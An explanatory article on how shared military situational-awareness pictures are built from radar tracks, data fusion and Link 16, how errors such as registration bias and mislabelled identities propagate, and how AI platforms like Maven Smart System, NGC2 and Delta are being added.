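# Error propagation in shared AI-generated situational awareness for military command

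## What is a common operating picture?

A common operating picture is a single display of forces, contacts and terrain that several military headquarters share. It uses symbols to mark friendly, hostile, neutral and unidentified objects on a digital map, and a staff officer in a brigade headquarters can see the same symbols as a general a thousand kilometres away. The information comes from radars, satellites, drones, position beacons, databases and typed reports. Software combines much of it, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work. Sharing one picture reduces disputes among commanders over whose map is right, but it also means that an error can reach all of them.

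US doctrine uses the term "common operational picture", which the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command" that helps commands plan together and stay aware of the situation. Militerm's *COP*, an entry in Estonia's database of military terms, gives both the American definition and a looser one, in which the picture is "tailored to the user's requirements" and rests on data several commands share. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the picture consists of layers over a map, which may show the location, status and capabilities of friendly and hostile forces, civilian groups, critical infrastructure and current actions. Much of this comes from the "recognized pictures" of subordinate commands, each of which shows the air,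 sea or land situation as the responsible command has compiled and evaluated it.

In American practice, a common operating picture has long been closer to a tailored view of shared data than to an identical display. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) let each user filter the database by region and role. A site could also adapt the symbols on its own screens, but it had to use the standard ones when sending tracks to others and a single reference system for all positions. The headquarters therefore shared a database, and any errors in it remained when officers filtered the entries they saw.

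### Tracks, fusion and levels of command

The basic entry in the picture is the track, which is the system's running estimate of the position, motion and identity of one object, such as an aircraft, ship, missile or radio transmitter. A ship symbol represents a calculation that a ship of a certain kind is probably there, but a commander looking at the symbol can easily forget that it is an estimate. Ground forces often appear as units, with one symbol standing for several hundred people and their vehicles and weapons.

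Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into one estimate. Suppose a coastal radar detects an object at sea, and a few seconds later a patrol aircraft reports a frigate at nearly the same spot. The system or an operator must first decide whether both reports describe the same object, a step called association (the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it correlation). If the answer is yes, fusion produces a single track with the radar's position and the aircraft's identification.

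Common operating pictures exist at several levels of command. At the tactical level are the ships, squadrons and ground units that do the fighting. Above them there may be a joint task force, a temporary headquarters over army, navy and air units for one operation, and above that a combatant command, which in most cases runs all US forces in one region of the world. The strategic level, in Washington, is at the top. Under the 2008 rules, local sites gathered and reconciled tracks and passed them up to a fusion centre, which assembled the picture for the whole region. US Strategic Command had been merging the regional pictures into a global one since June 2006. A synchronization tool also sent the results of correlation and fusion back out across the network of servers.

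The tactical picture is closest to the sensors. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012), each component commander in a task force (air, land, maritime, special operations) maintains one in real time or close to it. The task force merges these into a common tactical picture. The common operating picture takes selected data from there and adds information such as plans, supplies, weather and unit readiness. It is broader but less current, since some of its contents arrive well after the event. A crew about to fire at an aircraft needs the tactical picture, while a regional commander deciding where to send fuel next week can use older data if there is more of it.

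An intelligence picture holds what analysts have concluded about the enemy's units, their locations and their equipment. Some of it comes from live tracks, but much comes from databases of enemy forces and interpreted imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rated this processed information highly but warned track managers, who maintain the entries, that it arrives late. The common operating picture can show a radar detection from a few seconds ago and an analyst's judgement from yesterday side by side as similar symbols.

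### Shared display, shared understanding

Situational awareness exists in a person's mind, and a screen can at most help to produce it. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, gave the standard account in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An officer who sees twelve vehicle symbols near a bridge has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she recognises them as a bridging company with its escort, and the third if she expects a river crossing before dawn.

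A shared display helps most with the first of these. Two commanders may see the same twelve symbols, and one may conclude that an attack is coming while the other, who knows that the bridge collapsed last week, concludes that the enemy is repairing it. Neither has misread the screen. They bring different knowledge to it, and the display has no place for most of that knowledge. (People also misread displays that are perfectly accurate, which is a separate failure.)

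By 2003 the Pentagon was moving towards a "user-defined operational picture", in which officers would pull the information they needed from common sources. In Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003), Guthrie, speaking for the new doctrine, said the goal was for everybody to understand what is happening, which she thought did not require giving everyone the same view. She wanted people to look at different things and then bring their views together. This approach has merit because people who look at different material can catch each other's mistakes, but only if the material really is different. Two views of one database may share every error in it. In 2021 the official definition of a common operating picture still specified a "single identical display".

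More information does not always help. NATO cautions that a large volume of information can restrict a commander's awareness if it is badly managed. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis in which decision quality rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls. Matei and Reed conclude that each level of command should receive a selection suited to its task, with rich data flowing up from the field and short, purposeful guidance flowing down. This is a reasonable answer to overload, but it makes officers depend heavily on the person or system that makes the selection, because they cannot question a report that has been filtered out.

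### From plotting tables to linked sensors

Headquarters kept shared pictures long before they had computers. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, RAF Fighter Command tracked German raids with counters on large table maps. Radar stations telephoned in their detections, a filter room reconciled them, and plotters moved the counters while controllers watched from above. The counters' colours matched five-minute segments on the wall clock, so anyone in the room could see how old a plot was. Designers of electronic displays have also had to find ways to show the age of data, and have not always done it as clearly.

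Hand plotting could not keep up with jet aircraft, so the US Navy developed the Naval Tactical Data System, which went to sea in the early 1960s. Shipboard computers maintained the tracks, and a radio data link passed them between ships, so a crew could act on an aircraft that only another ship's radar had detected. This was a large gain, but it also made crews rely heavily on sensors they could not inspect.

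The Global Command and Control System, which the Pentagon brought into service in 1996, extended the idea from the fleet to all the US armed forces. NATO followed with its own project. Fanti and Beach (2002), in *NATO initial common operational picture capability project*, describe its aim as showing the recognized maritime, air and ground pictures on a single screen, with plans, logistics and intelligence added. Waterman (2025), in *Why Intelligence Agencies Think They Can Finally Build a Common Picture*, reports that US defence intelligence agencies had tried three times in a decade to build a "common intelligence picture", a single stream of the information commanders need. The first two attempts failed, and officials expected the third to go better.

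The United States currently aims to link sensors and commands across all its services, and with allies, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. This effort, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is a collection of programmes with no single central machine. Some of the software is already in use, including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform on which US commands and NATO view and act on fused data. Matei and Reed summarise the purpose of the Pentagon's strategy as letting a commander observe, decide and act faster than an adversary.

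### What commanders use it for

The most common use is coordination. Forces that share a picture know where the others are, what they intend and what restrictions apply to them. NATO also includes the locations of neutral agencies, protected sites and civilians. A brigade commander can see that the neighbouring brigade has stopped at a river and can halt his own advance before he exposes its flank. The picture also saves many telephone calls. In 2008 the Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed that staff in Washington could use it to answer their superiors' questions with little disturbance to commanders in the field. They also expected shared awareness to speed up decisions and reduce uncertainty. The Joint Chiefs were describing their own system and gave no measurements, but it is easy to see how a shared picture could help, since people who already agree on where things are can go straight to discussing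 what to do.

Commanders also use the picture to avoid firing on their own side. Before an artillery battery shoots, its staff can check the target area for friendly units. The check works only if those units appear on the display, and an area that looks empty may contain units that have not reported their positions.

To choose targets, an officer needs combat identification, which the Department of Defense defines as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. The accuracy required therefore depends on the decision. "Probably a military truck" may be enough to send a drone for a closer look but far too little to justify a missile. The same track can be used for both decisions without any change to its symbol.

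### Five ways a picture can be wrong

A picture can go wrong in five basic ways.

1. An object is missing. A special operations patrol is lying on a hillside, but its location is too secret for the shared display. Artillery officers see an empty hill. This need not involve any malfunction: the 2008 rules called for the positions of special forces only "when classification permits".
2. The picture contains an object that does not exist. Two sensors report one ship, the system fails to match the reports, and the display shows two ships.
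3. An object has the wrong position. A clerk copies the coordinates of a fuel depot from an old map that uses a different reference system, and the symbol lands a hundred metres or more from the depot, on top of a school.
4. An object has the wrong identity. The radar has correctly located a small, fast boat, and the label calls it a naval patrol craft. It is a fishing boat.
5. An entry is stale. A drone found a tank company in a wood at dawn. The company left at noon, and at three o'clock its symbol is still in the wood.

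An entry can become stale without anyone making a mistake, because the situation can change after an accurate report. How far it can change depends on how old an entry the rules allow. In 2008 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set desired age limits of three minutes for any aircraft, fifteen minutes for a friendly ship and twenty-four hours for a hostile one. Friendly ships can report their own positions, but enemy ships seldom do. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a hostile ship's symbol could meet the standard and still be that far from the ship. In a 2012 sample order, the Joint Chiefs called for air tracks to be updated every three minutes and deleted after an hour, in which time a jet flying at 480 knots covers the same distance.

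Stricter rules would reduce some errors but tend to cause others. If the system deletes old tracks sooner, fewer stale entries remain, but a submarine that no sensor has detected for six hours disappears from the display even though it is still at sea. Merging removes the duplicate when two tracks represent one ship, but it hides a ship when they represent two vessels sailing close together. For this reason, the 2008 rules let only the authority that had reported a track delete or merge it. Designated managers could override this if they had sufficient evidence of an error, and the rules called for "extreme caution" with deletions.

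Whether an outdated symbol or a missing one does more harm depends on how the picture is used. When an artillery officer is checking for friendly troops, a friendly symbol that should have been removed an hour ago delays his shot, but a missing one may get a patrol killed. When he is choosing a target, an outdated enemy symbol is more dangerous, because the shells fall on an empty wood or on whoever has moved into it since.

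## How do sensor reports become one picture?

An airliner is flying east at 250 metres per second, about 100 kilometres from each of two ground radars, A and B. Before it appears as a single symbol in a distant headquarters, both radars must detect it, and software must align their measurements, match them, smooth them over time and combine them. Then an operator or a program attaches an identity, and a data link carries the result to everyone else. Each step uses the previous step's output, with little chance to check it. In the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest*, the journal of a laboratory that does research for the US Navy, McDonald describes how detection and tracking errors "ripple through" the later matching and leave the tactical picture ambiguous.

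### Detection

A radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The output is a report with a time, a distance, a bearing and sometimes a height.

Receivers also pick up noise, along with echoes from birds, rain and hills, so designers set a threshold that a signal must exceed before the radar reports it. Raising the threshold reduces false reports but makes the radar miss more aircraft with faint echoes. The radar cannot detect an aircraft behind a mountain or below the horizon at any threshold, because no echo reaches the receiver.

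Many radars also transmit a coded signal that triggers an automatic reply from a transponder, a radio aboard the aircraft. The replies are stronger than echoes and carry a code, but they introduce other errors. Gertz (1977), in a technical report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, discusses several of them. A reply that bounces off a building can produce a false target in the wrong direction. One aircraft can produce two reports in a single sweep (a "split"). An aircraft close to the radar can produce a ring of reports at many bearings, because its transponder replies to signals that leak from the sides of the antenna.

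### Registration

Each radar measures positions relative to its own antenna and north alignment, and times them with its own clock. Registration converts the reports from different radars to one frame of position and time. For an airliner 100 kilometres away, an error of less than half a degree in a radar's alignment moves the reported position sideways by 800 metres. A clock error of 3.2 seconds moves it just as far along the airliner's path. Engineers call a constant error like these a bias. Averaging many measurements tends to cancel random errors, but it does not remove a bias because every measurement contains the same error.

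To find the bias, software compares the positions that the two radars give for the same aircraft. The US Navy calls this procedure gridlock. Miller explains in the same journal that the program measures the difference between the local and remote positions of a target at a chosen moment, repeats this several times, then adjusts the formulas that convert one set of coordinates into the other. The early shipboard equipment was awkward to use. Miller reports that it ran from a separate terminal, where an operator had to type in data that the ship's combat system already held.

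The procedure is partly circular. Operators can compare two radars' positions for an aircraft only if they know both radars are tracking the same one, which the next step is supposed to establish. They can avoid this problem by starting with an aircraft that has no others near it. A harder problem is that gridlock only makes the radars agree with each other. If radar A points half a degree off and a technician aligns radar B with it, both will put the airliner 800 metres from its true position.

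An outside reference can help correct errors in units' positions. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four US services, describes one built into Link 16, the radio network that carries tracks between units. Link 16 terminals calculate their distances from one another by timing transmissions. If at least two units independently and accurately know their own positions, the network can work out accurate positions for all the others. Units that took their positions from the same faulty source would not meet that condition.

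### Association

Once the positions are aligned, the software can match them. Suppose site A's estimate of the airliner's position has a standard deviation of 100 metres along each axis (east–west and north–south), and site B's has one of 200 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, about two thirds of A's errors along an axis will be smaller than 100 metres. The two sites will almost never give exactly the same position, so the software needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept.

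The usual rule compares the disagreement with the amount that chance would produce. When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the variance of the difference between A and B is 100² + 200² = 50,000 square metres per axis. The software squares the difference along each axis, divides by 50,000 and adds the two results. For two reports of one aircraft, this squared distance is below 9.21 in 99 cases out of 100. Engineers call that limit the gate, and in this example it is a circle with a radius of about 680 metres.

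Suppose that registration has missed the 800-metre bias in radar A. Leaving random errors aside, the squared distance is 800² / 50,000 = 12.8. This is above the gate of 9.21, so the software opens a second track. Headquarters then sees two airliners flying side by side. With random errors included, roughly one independent comparison in four would still fall inside the gate, so the duplicate might come and go. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of 50,000 covers only the random errors and leaves out the bias.

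Designers can add an allowance for misalignment. An allowance with a standard deviation of 400 metres raises the variance to 210,000 square metres per axis and lowers the squared distance to about 3, so the system treats the two reports as one aircraft. But the gate's radius is now almost 1,400 metres, so the system may also treat two aircraft flying a kilometre apart as one.

In crowded airspace, a bias can cause a worse error by making the software combine reports of two different aircraft. If a fighter is flying 800 metres to one side of the airliner, radar A's position for the airliner may exactly match radar B's position for the fighter. The software then treats the two reports as one aircraft and attaches what operators know about one to the other.

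Some programs delay deciding how reports match. Mitzel's *Use of Multiple Sensors in Wide-Area Correlation/Tracking of Ships* describes one that keeps a table of possible matchings, each with a probability, and revises them as reports arrive. It drops a report once that report is a false alarm in every remaining matching, and it outputs the most likely matchings with their probabilities. Ships move slowly enough to allow some delay. This method also preserves uncertainty that a single yes-or-no decision would discard, although an ordinary map symbol has no obvious place to show that uncertainty.

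### Filtering

Radar A's figure of 100 metres is the result of a calculation. A single measurement is noisier than that and gives little idea of where the aircraft is heading, so a filter combines successive measurements into a running estimate of position and velocity. The most widely used method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

The filter repeats a cycle of prediction and correction. It first takes the last known position and velocity and calculates where the aircraft should be by the time of the next measurement. The uncertainty grows during this step, because the aircraft may have turned or changed speed. When the measurement arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

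new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple case, the gain *K* is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction and measurement variances, so it lies between 0 and 1. The new measurement therefore gets more weight when the prediction is uncertain and less when the radar is noisy.

Ten seconds after its last update, the filter predicts that the airliner is 2,500 metres further east, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. A measurement with a standard deviation of about 115 metres puts it at 2,600 metres. The gain is 0.75, so the new estimate is 2,575 metres. Its standard deviation is 100 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement. This reduction in uncertainty is the main benefit of filtering and the reason a track is generally more reliable than the latest echo.

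The result depends on the assumptions about how aircraft move. If the designer assumes that airliners rarely turn, the predicted variance stays small, the gain falls, and the filter gives little weight to measurements of an airliner that is turning. The track then continues straight for a while after the aircraft has turned. When measurements stop, many systems let a track "coast" on prediction alone for a time, which is sensible if the aircraft has passed behind a hill. But the symbol keeps moving smoothly across the screen and can look live when the last detection was half a minute ago.

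A filter cannot remove a bias that is present in every measurement. If radar A places the airliner 800 metres too far north in every sweep, the track becomes steady but stays 800 metres too far north. The predictions still agree with the measurements, and the calculated uncertainty shrinks as usual.

### Combining two tracks

Once the software has assigned tracks A and B to the same aircraft, it can combine them. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. This is 1/10,000 for A and 1/40,000 for B, so A's position gets 80 per cent of the weight and B's gets 20 per cent. The combined variance is 1 / (1/10,000 + 1/40,000) = 8,000 square metres, so the standard deviation is about 89 metres. This is the same calculation as the Kalman correction, with B's estimate in place of the prediction.

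The improvement from 100 metres to 89 understates the benefit of a second radar because the example treats errors as equal in all directions. Most radars measure distance much better than bearing, so at long range the target's likely positions form a thin strip across the line of sight. Two radars viewing the target from different angles produce strips that cross, and their overlap can be far smaller than either strip. A second radar also maintains the track when the first breaks down or a mountain blocks its beam.

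The 89-metre figure holds only if the two errors are independent. If both estimates depend partly on the same original report, the formula counts that report twice and gives a standard deviation that is too small. An undetected bias also makes the combined track less accurate than its standard deviation suggests. Suppose an operator sees the duplicate airliner and merges the two tracks by hand without correcting radar A. Radar A has four fifths of the weight, so the combined track is about 640 metres from the aircraft, more than seven times the stated standard deviation. Merging the tracks also removes the duplicate, which was the only visible sign that something was wrong.

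### Identification

So far the system has estimated where an object is and how it is moving. Next it assigns the object an identity, using a different kind of evidence.

- Transponder replies are often the quickest evidence. Military aircraft carry an encrypted version known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend.
- Flight plans allow an operator to check whether an airliner should be in this place at this time.
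- Behaviour includes speed, height, direction and whether the aircraft keeps to a civil air route.
- Self-reports come from friendly units on Link 16, which regularly transmit their own position and identity in encrypted form. The Air Land Sea Application Center considers this one of the link's most important benefits, because it can reduce the risk of firing on friendly forces.

Software may apply fixed rules to some of this evidence, and an operator judges the rest. The result is a label such as "friend", "neutral", "suspect", "hostile" or "unknown". On Link 16 the label can be more specific, and the manual gives the example of a Canadian F/A-18 fighter on combat air patrol.

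The absence of a reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If an area contains 95 friendly aircraft and five hostile ones, and one friendly transponder in twenty is broken or set to the wrong code, about five friendly aircraft will stay silent, as will the five hostile ones. On this evidence alone, a silent aircraft is about as likely to be friendly as hostile. The other kinds of evidence are also imperfect, since flight plans change, bombers can fly along civil routes, and airliners stray from them.

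An error in an aircraft's identity tends to last longer than an error in its position. Each radar sweep measures the position again, so a random error soon shrinks. The radar does not measure whether the aircraft is hostile, and even perfectly accurate positions are compatible with almost any identity label. The label stays on the track until new evidence arrives or someone reviews the old evidence. Officers elsewhere usually receive the label without the reasons for it, so it is hard for them to object. Crews have shot down aircraft that they or their systems had misidentified.

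A correct identity can also move to the wrong aircraft. When two aircraft fly close together and separate again, the software may continue each track with the other aircraft's reports. Gertz treats a related fault, the swapping of transponder codes between tracks, as a separate problem. After such a swap, the display still shows one friend and one enemy in plausible positions, so nothing looks unusual.

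### Distribution over Link 16

The finished track must then reach other units. Stevens's *Single Integrated Air Picture* describes Link 16 as the primary network that all the US services use to build a picture of the air. It divides time into 12-second frames of 1,536 slots, and each unit transmits in the slots that planners have assigned to it. The network doesn't need a central station to run it, so it keeps working if it loses almost any single member. For example, an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, constantly sends updated tracks to the fighters it controls, to air defence artillery and to command posts on the ground (NDU Press, 2014).

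If every unit that detected the airliner reported it, the network would fill with duplicates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that rules on "reporting responsibility" and matching algorithms determine which unit holding a track transmits it. This is generally the unit with the best data on the aircraft. The others keep their own tracks without transmitting them, and one of them takes over if its data become clearly better or the reports stop. This saves capacity and prevents duplicates as long as the units recognise that they are tracking the same aircraft. If the association has failed, two units may each report the airliner under a different number.

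To compare their data, units use a track quality value from 0 to 15. The Air Land Sea Application Center states that each value stands for a defined range of positional accuracy, and that the highest requires an accuracy better than 50 feet, or about 15 metres. A value of 0 marks a track from a unit that has no integrated sensors and does not report in real time. This common scale improved on older links, where the scale ended at 7 and each type of platform defined its own values. But a unit can base the value only on the errors it knows about. In the example, site A has the smaller standard deviation, so it has the higher track quality and becomes the reporting unit. Site A then sends the whole network a position that is wrong by 800 metres, while site B, which has the correct position, transmits nothing.

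The track number is a five-character tag that lets everyone refer to the same object. Orders, identity changes and engagement reports all use it. If a controller tells a pilot to intercept track 04321, the pilot will go to whatever aircraft carries that number on the display. If the number changes, operators can lose the link between the aircraft and what they know about it. The number can change when a radar loses the aircraft and finds it again, or when an operator removes a duplicate track.

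Distribution adds delays and losses. The airliner travels three kilometres during one 12-second frame, so receiving systems must calculate its present position from the last report. Messages can also lose information when they pass from one link to another. In 2000, some US warships still translated Link 16 messages into an older format for their combat systems. The Air Land Sea Application Center warned that this removed Link 16's additional content and greater accuracy, and that operators on those ships could not tell which link a message had originally come from. Some older ships also needed filters to keep the volume of tracks from overloading their displays, and a filter can hide an aircraft that the rest of the network shows. Moving tracks between links was still a problem in 2022, when Wood, Garza and colleagues wrote in *Common Message Sets Across Data Links* that a track moved off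 its original link may lose most of its properties and become too imprecise for use with weapons.

Even two systems on the same link may disagree, because each processes the standard messages in its own way. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, says common symptoms include displays that show different identities, speeds or positions for the same aircraft, or show it as two tracks. CNA's analysts found the problem in 1984 when they tested the Navy's Aegis air defence system, which tracked aircraft very well but was much less effective at sharing the results.

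### Measuring the quality of an air picture

Nextgov's *Task force shaping view of air threats* (2000) reports that a Pentagon task force, chartered in October 2000, was to examine how the services combined their sensor data into a shared air picture and recommend engineering changes within a year. The goal was a "single integrated air picture" (SIAP), and measuring progress towards it required agreed definitions. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defined the picture's attributes and gave a formula for each.

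The table applies these formulas to an invented case. Ten aircraft are in the area for one hour, and three headquarters hold identical tracks. Nine aircraft have tracks. One of the nine, the airliner, has two tracks because of radar A's bias. One is labelled "hostile" and the other "neutral". Another track corresponds to no real aircraft. One aircraft is still unidentified, and another changes its track number halfway through the hour. All tracks of real aircraft are 100 metres off, except the biased one, which is 800 metres off.

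| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track ÷ all aircraft | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Clarity: ambiguous tracks | Tracks of real aircraft ÷ aircraft with tracks | 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11 (ideal: 1) |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Tracks with no aircraft ÷ all tracks | 1 of 11, or 9% |
| Continuity: number changes | Changes of track number ÷ total tracking time | 1 in 9 hours |
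| Continuity: longest segment | Longest time under one number ÷ time in the area, over all aircraft | 85% |
| Position accuracy | Root mean square of the position errors | 270 m |
| Identification completeness | Identified aircraft ÷ aircraft with tracks | 8 of 9, or 89% |
| Identification correctness | Correctly identified aircraft ÷ aircraft with tracks | 7 of 9, or 78% |
| Identification clarity | Aircraft with both a right and a wrong label ÷ aircraft with tracks | 1 of 9, or 11% (ideal: 0) |
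| Commonality | Tracks of real aircraft that all units hold with the same number, position and identity ÷ those that at least one unit holds | 10 of 10, or 100% |

Commonality is 100 per cent here even though one aircraft is missing and another appears twice, because the formula compares the headquarters' pictures with one another, not with the actual aircraft. If all three headquarters showed each aircraft at the same point 800 metres from its true position, the score would still be 100 per cent. The task force did not suggest that commonality was enough, so it included seven other measures. Commonality is still useful because commanders whose pictures differ may give conflicting orders. It tends to fall as more units join the network, so a high score is harder to achieve across a large force.

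The task force did not treat timeliness as a separate quality, reasoning that late data would show up as lower completeness, clarity and accuracy. That is reasonable for an overall score, but someone looking for the cause of a poor result has to measure delays separately, as the task force recommended. It also did not set a single standard of accuracy. For general awareness, a position only has to be accurate enough to match tracks correctly, but a unit that fires a missile using another unit's radar needs much greater accuracy. In a later briefing on the programme, Fairbairn (2006) still listed accuracy as a measure of performance, while completeness and continuity had become approved requirements. Funding ended a few years later. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) shows $12.9 million for the service's part of the work in 2010, $1.8 million in 2011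 and nothing for 2012.

Most of the measures also require knowing where the aircraft really were. On a test range, engineers can put recording instruments aboard. In a live exercise with civil traffic nearby, they may be unable to tell whether an unexplained track was an airliner or a false alarm, and in a war they would know even less. For such cases, the task force advised comparing one unit's picture with another's and checking each picture for consistency over time. These methods can find a duplicate or a changed label, but not an error that every unit shares and that does not change.

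## What does AI add, and how could it build a live three-dimensional view?

The matching and filtering described above follow formulas that engineers wrote. Armed forces are now adding mostly machine learning, in which a program gets its rules from examples. A program trained on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks can mark likely tanks in a new picture, and one trained on large amounts of text can answer questions about a set of reports. Commands already use both kinds of program with flat maps. A live three-dimensional view would need several more kinds, and the complete chain of programs still appears to be a proposal.

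### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project produces computer-vision models, which find objects in images, and led to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a detailed public account from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the platform combines drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

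To detect objects in an image, the vision model marks rectangles that may contain one, gives each a label such as "truck" and a score between 0 and 1, and discards those that score below a threshold. The rest appear on the screen as yellow boxes for an analyst to confirm or reject. As with a radar, lowering the threshold means fewer missed objects but more false alarms.

The platform also links records. Palantir's software stores data in what the company calls an ontology, a model of the types of things the data describe and how they are related. A truck can have a single entry, with the image, a radio intercept from the same place and the name of its probable unit attached. This saves a lot of searching. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing them. But each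 link is another association that could be wrong, and a wrong link attaches another vehicle's records to the truck's entry.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, compares the result to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots on the map are labeled with their coordinates, elevation and whether they are friend or foe. According to CSIS, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft and weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same system.

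Since about 2024, users have also been able to put questions to a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an exercise in Morocco where staff used Anthropic's model Claude to search what one officer called "an ocean of data" in plain English. The same officer said that a decision in one drill took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. This is one officer's comparison, but it is plausible that decisions have become faster. The Pentagon, which had already fallen out with Anthropic before the exercise, wants other models in the system, and a replacement may make different mistakes.

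Other evidence of speed is stronger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with about 20, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with detections already marked. Faster images should also make the picture more accurate, because objects have less time to move before commanders see the images.

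CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Pentagon presumably holds data that could settle whether the targets are right, but it has not published them.

Estimates of the number of Maven users vary. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by taking a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson spoke of more than 25,000 accounts in spring 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) has the newest figure, quoting James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the number rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Some of these people may not use it often.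 *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer. Since October, every Marine command has been able to get accounts.

NATO runs its own version of the Maven Smart System on its own servers. It reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and has permission to run on NATO's classified network. Rozouvan adds in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO built more than 50 applications for it in 2025 and that it complies with two NATO standards for attaching confidentiality labels to data. These labels show who may see an item but not how reliable it is. Reaching full technical operational capability means that the system meets the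 technical requirements of NATO's operational command, which does not show how often its detections are correct.

### Next Generation Command and Control, and Delta

The US Army is moving a second system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), from prototype to regular use. Army staffs have traditionally used separate software for artillery, supplies and airspace, often with separate databases. NGC2 puts the data in one shared layer that applications from many companies can read from and write to. In May 2026, soldiers tried it in Colorado with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, under simulated cyber and electronic attack. After a larger exercise in July, the Army declared it ready to expand. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) puts the main contract at up to $1.8 billion over five years.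 Nine more companies are to build applications, for $93.6 million in the first year, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

The roll-out is far from complete. In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, hopes to have NGC2 throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander told reporters that this depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The contractor Anduril says there is no fixed plan for the divisions after that (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*).

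An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026) that all levels of command can reach the same data layer, and that the commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". Raw data arrive sooner, but fewer people have had a chance to check them.

Ukraine's Delta has the longest record of any such system in a major war. Members of a volunteer group began developing it in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map on which soldiers could enter Russian positions. TechRadar's *Better than Palantir* reports that inaccurate entries piled up because nobody verified them properly, until commanders could not easily tell which reported equipment was really there. This failure did not involve AI. The developers later added satellite intelligence and about 350 surveillance cameras. Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and now has more than 200,000.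 In August 2025, the defence minister authorised it for all levels of the Ukrainian forces.

Other countries are now interested in Delta. The German army tested it in drone exercises (Safronov, 2026, *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*), and the German and Ukrainian defence ministers then signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to develop and use it jointly. Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). It will receive the software but none of Ukraine's operational data (Gândul, *Germania devine prima țară NATO cu acces la sistemul DELTA*). Delta's chief technology officer said he expects early foreign users to test the system rather than rely on it in operations (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system*).

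### From a flat map to a scene

All three systems show the battlefield mainly as a map. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) rightly complains that many systems still treat images as flat pictures, which limits what they can infer about a three-dimensional world. On a flat map, a patrol and an enemy position 400 metres apart look exposed to each other even if a ridge stands between them. In a three-dimensional scene, an officer could see the ridge, find a covered route for a helicopter or tell which floor of a building a team has reached.

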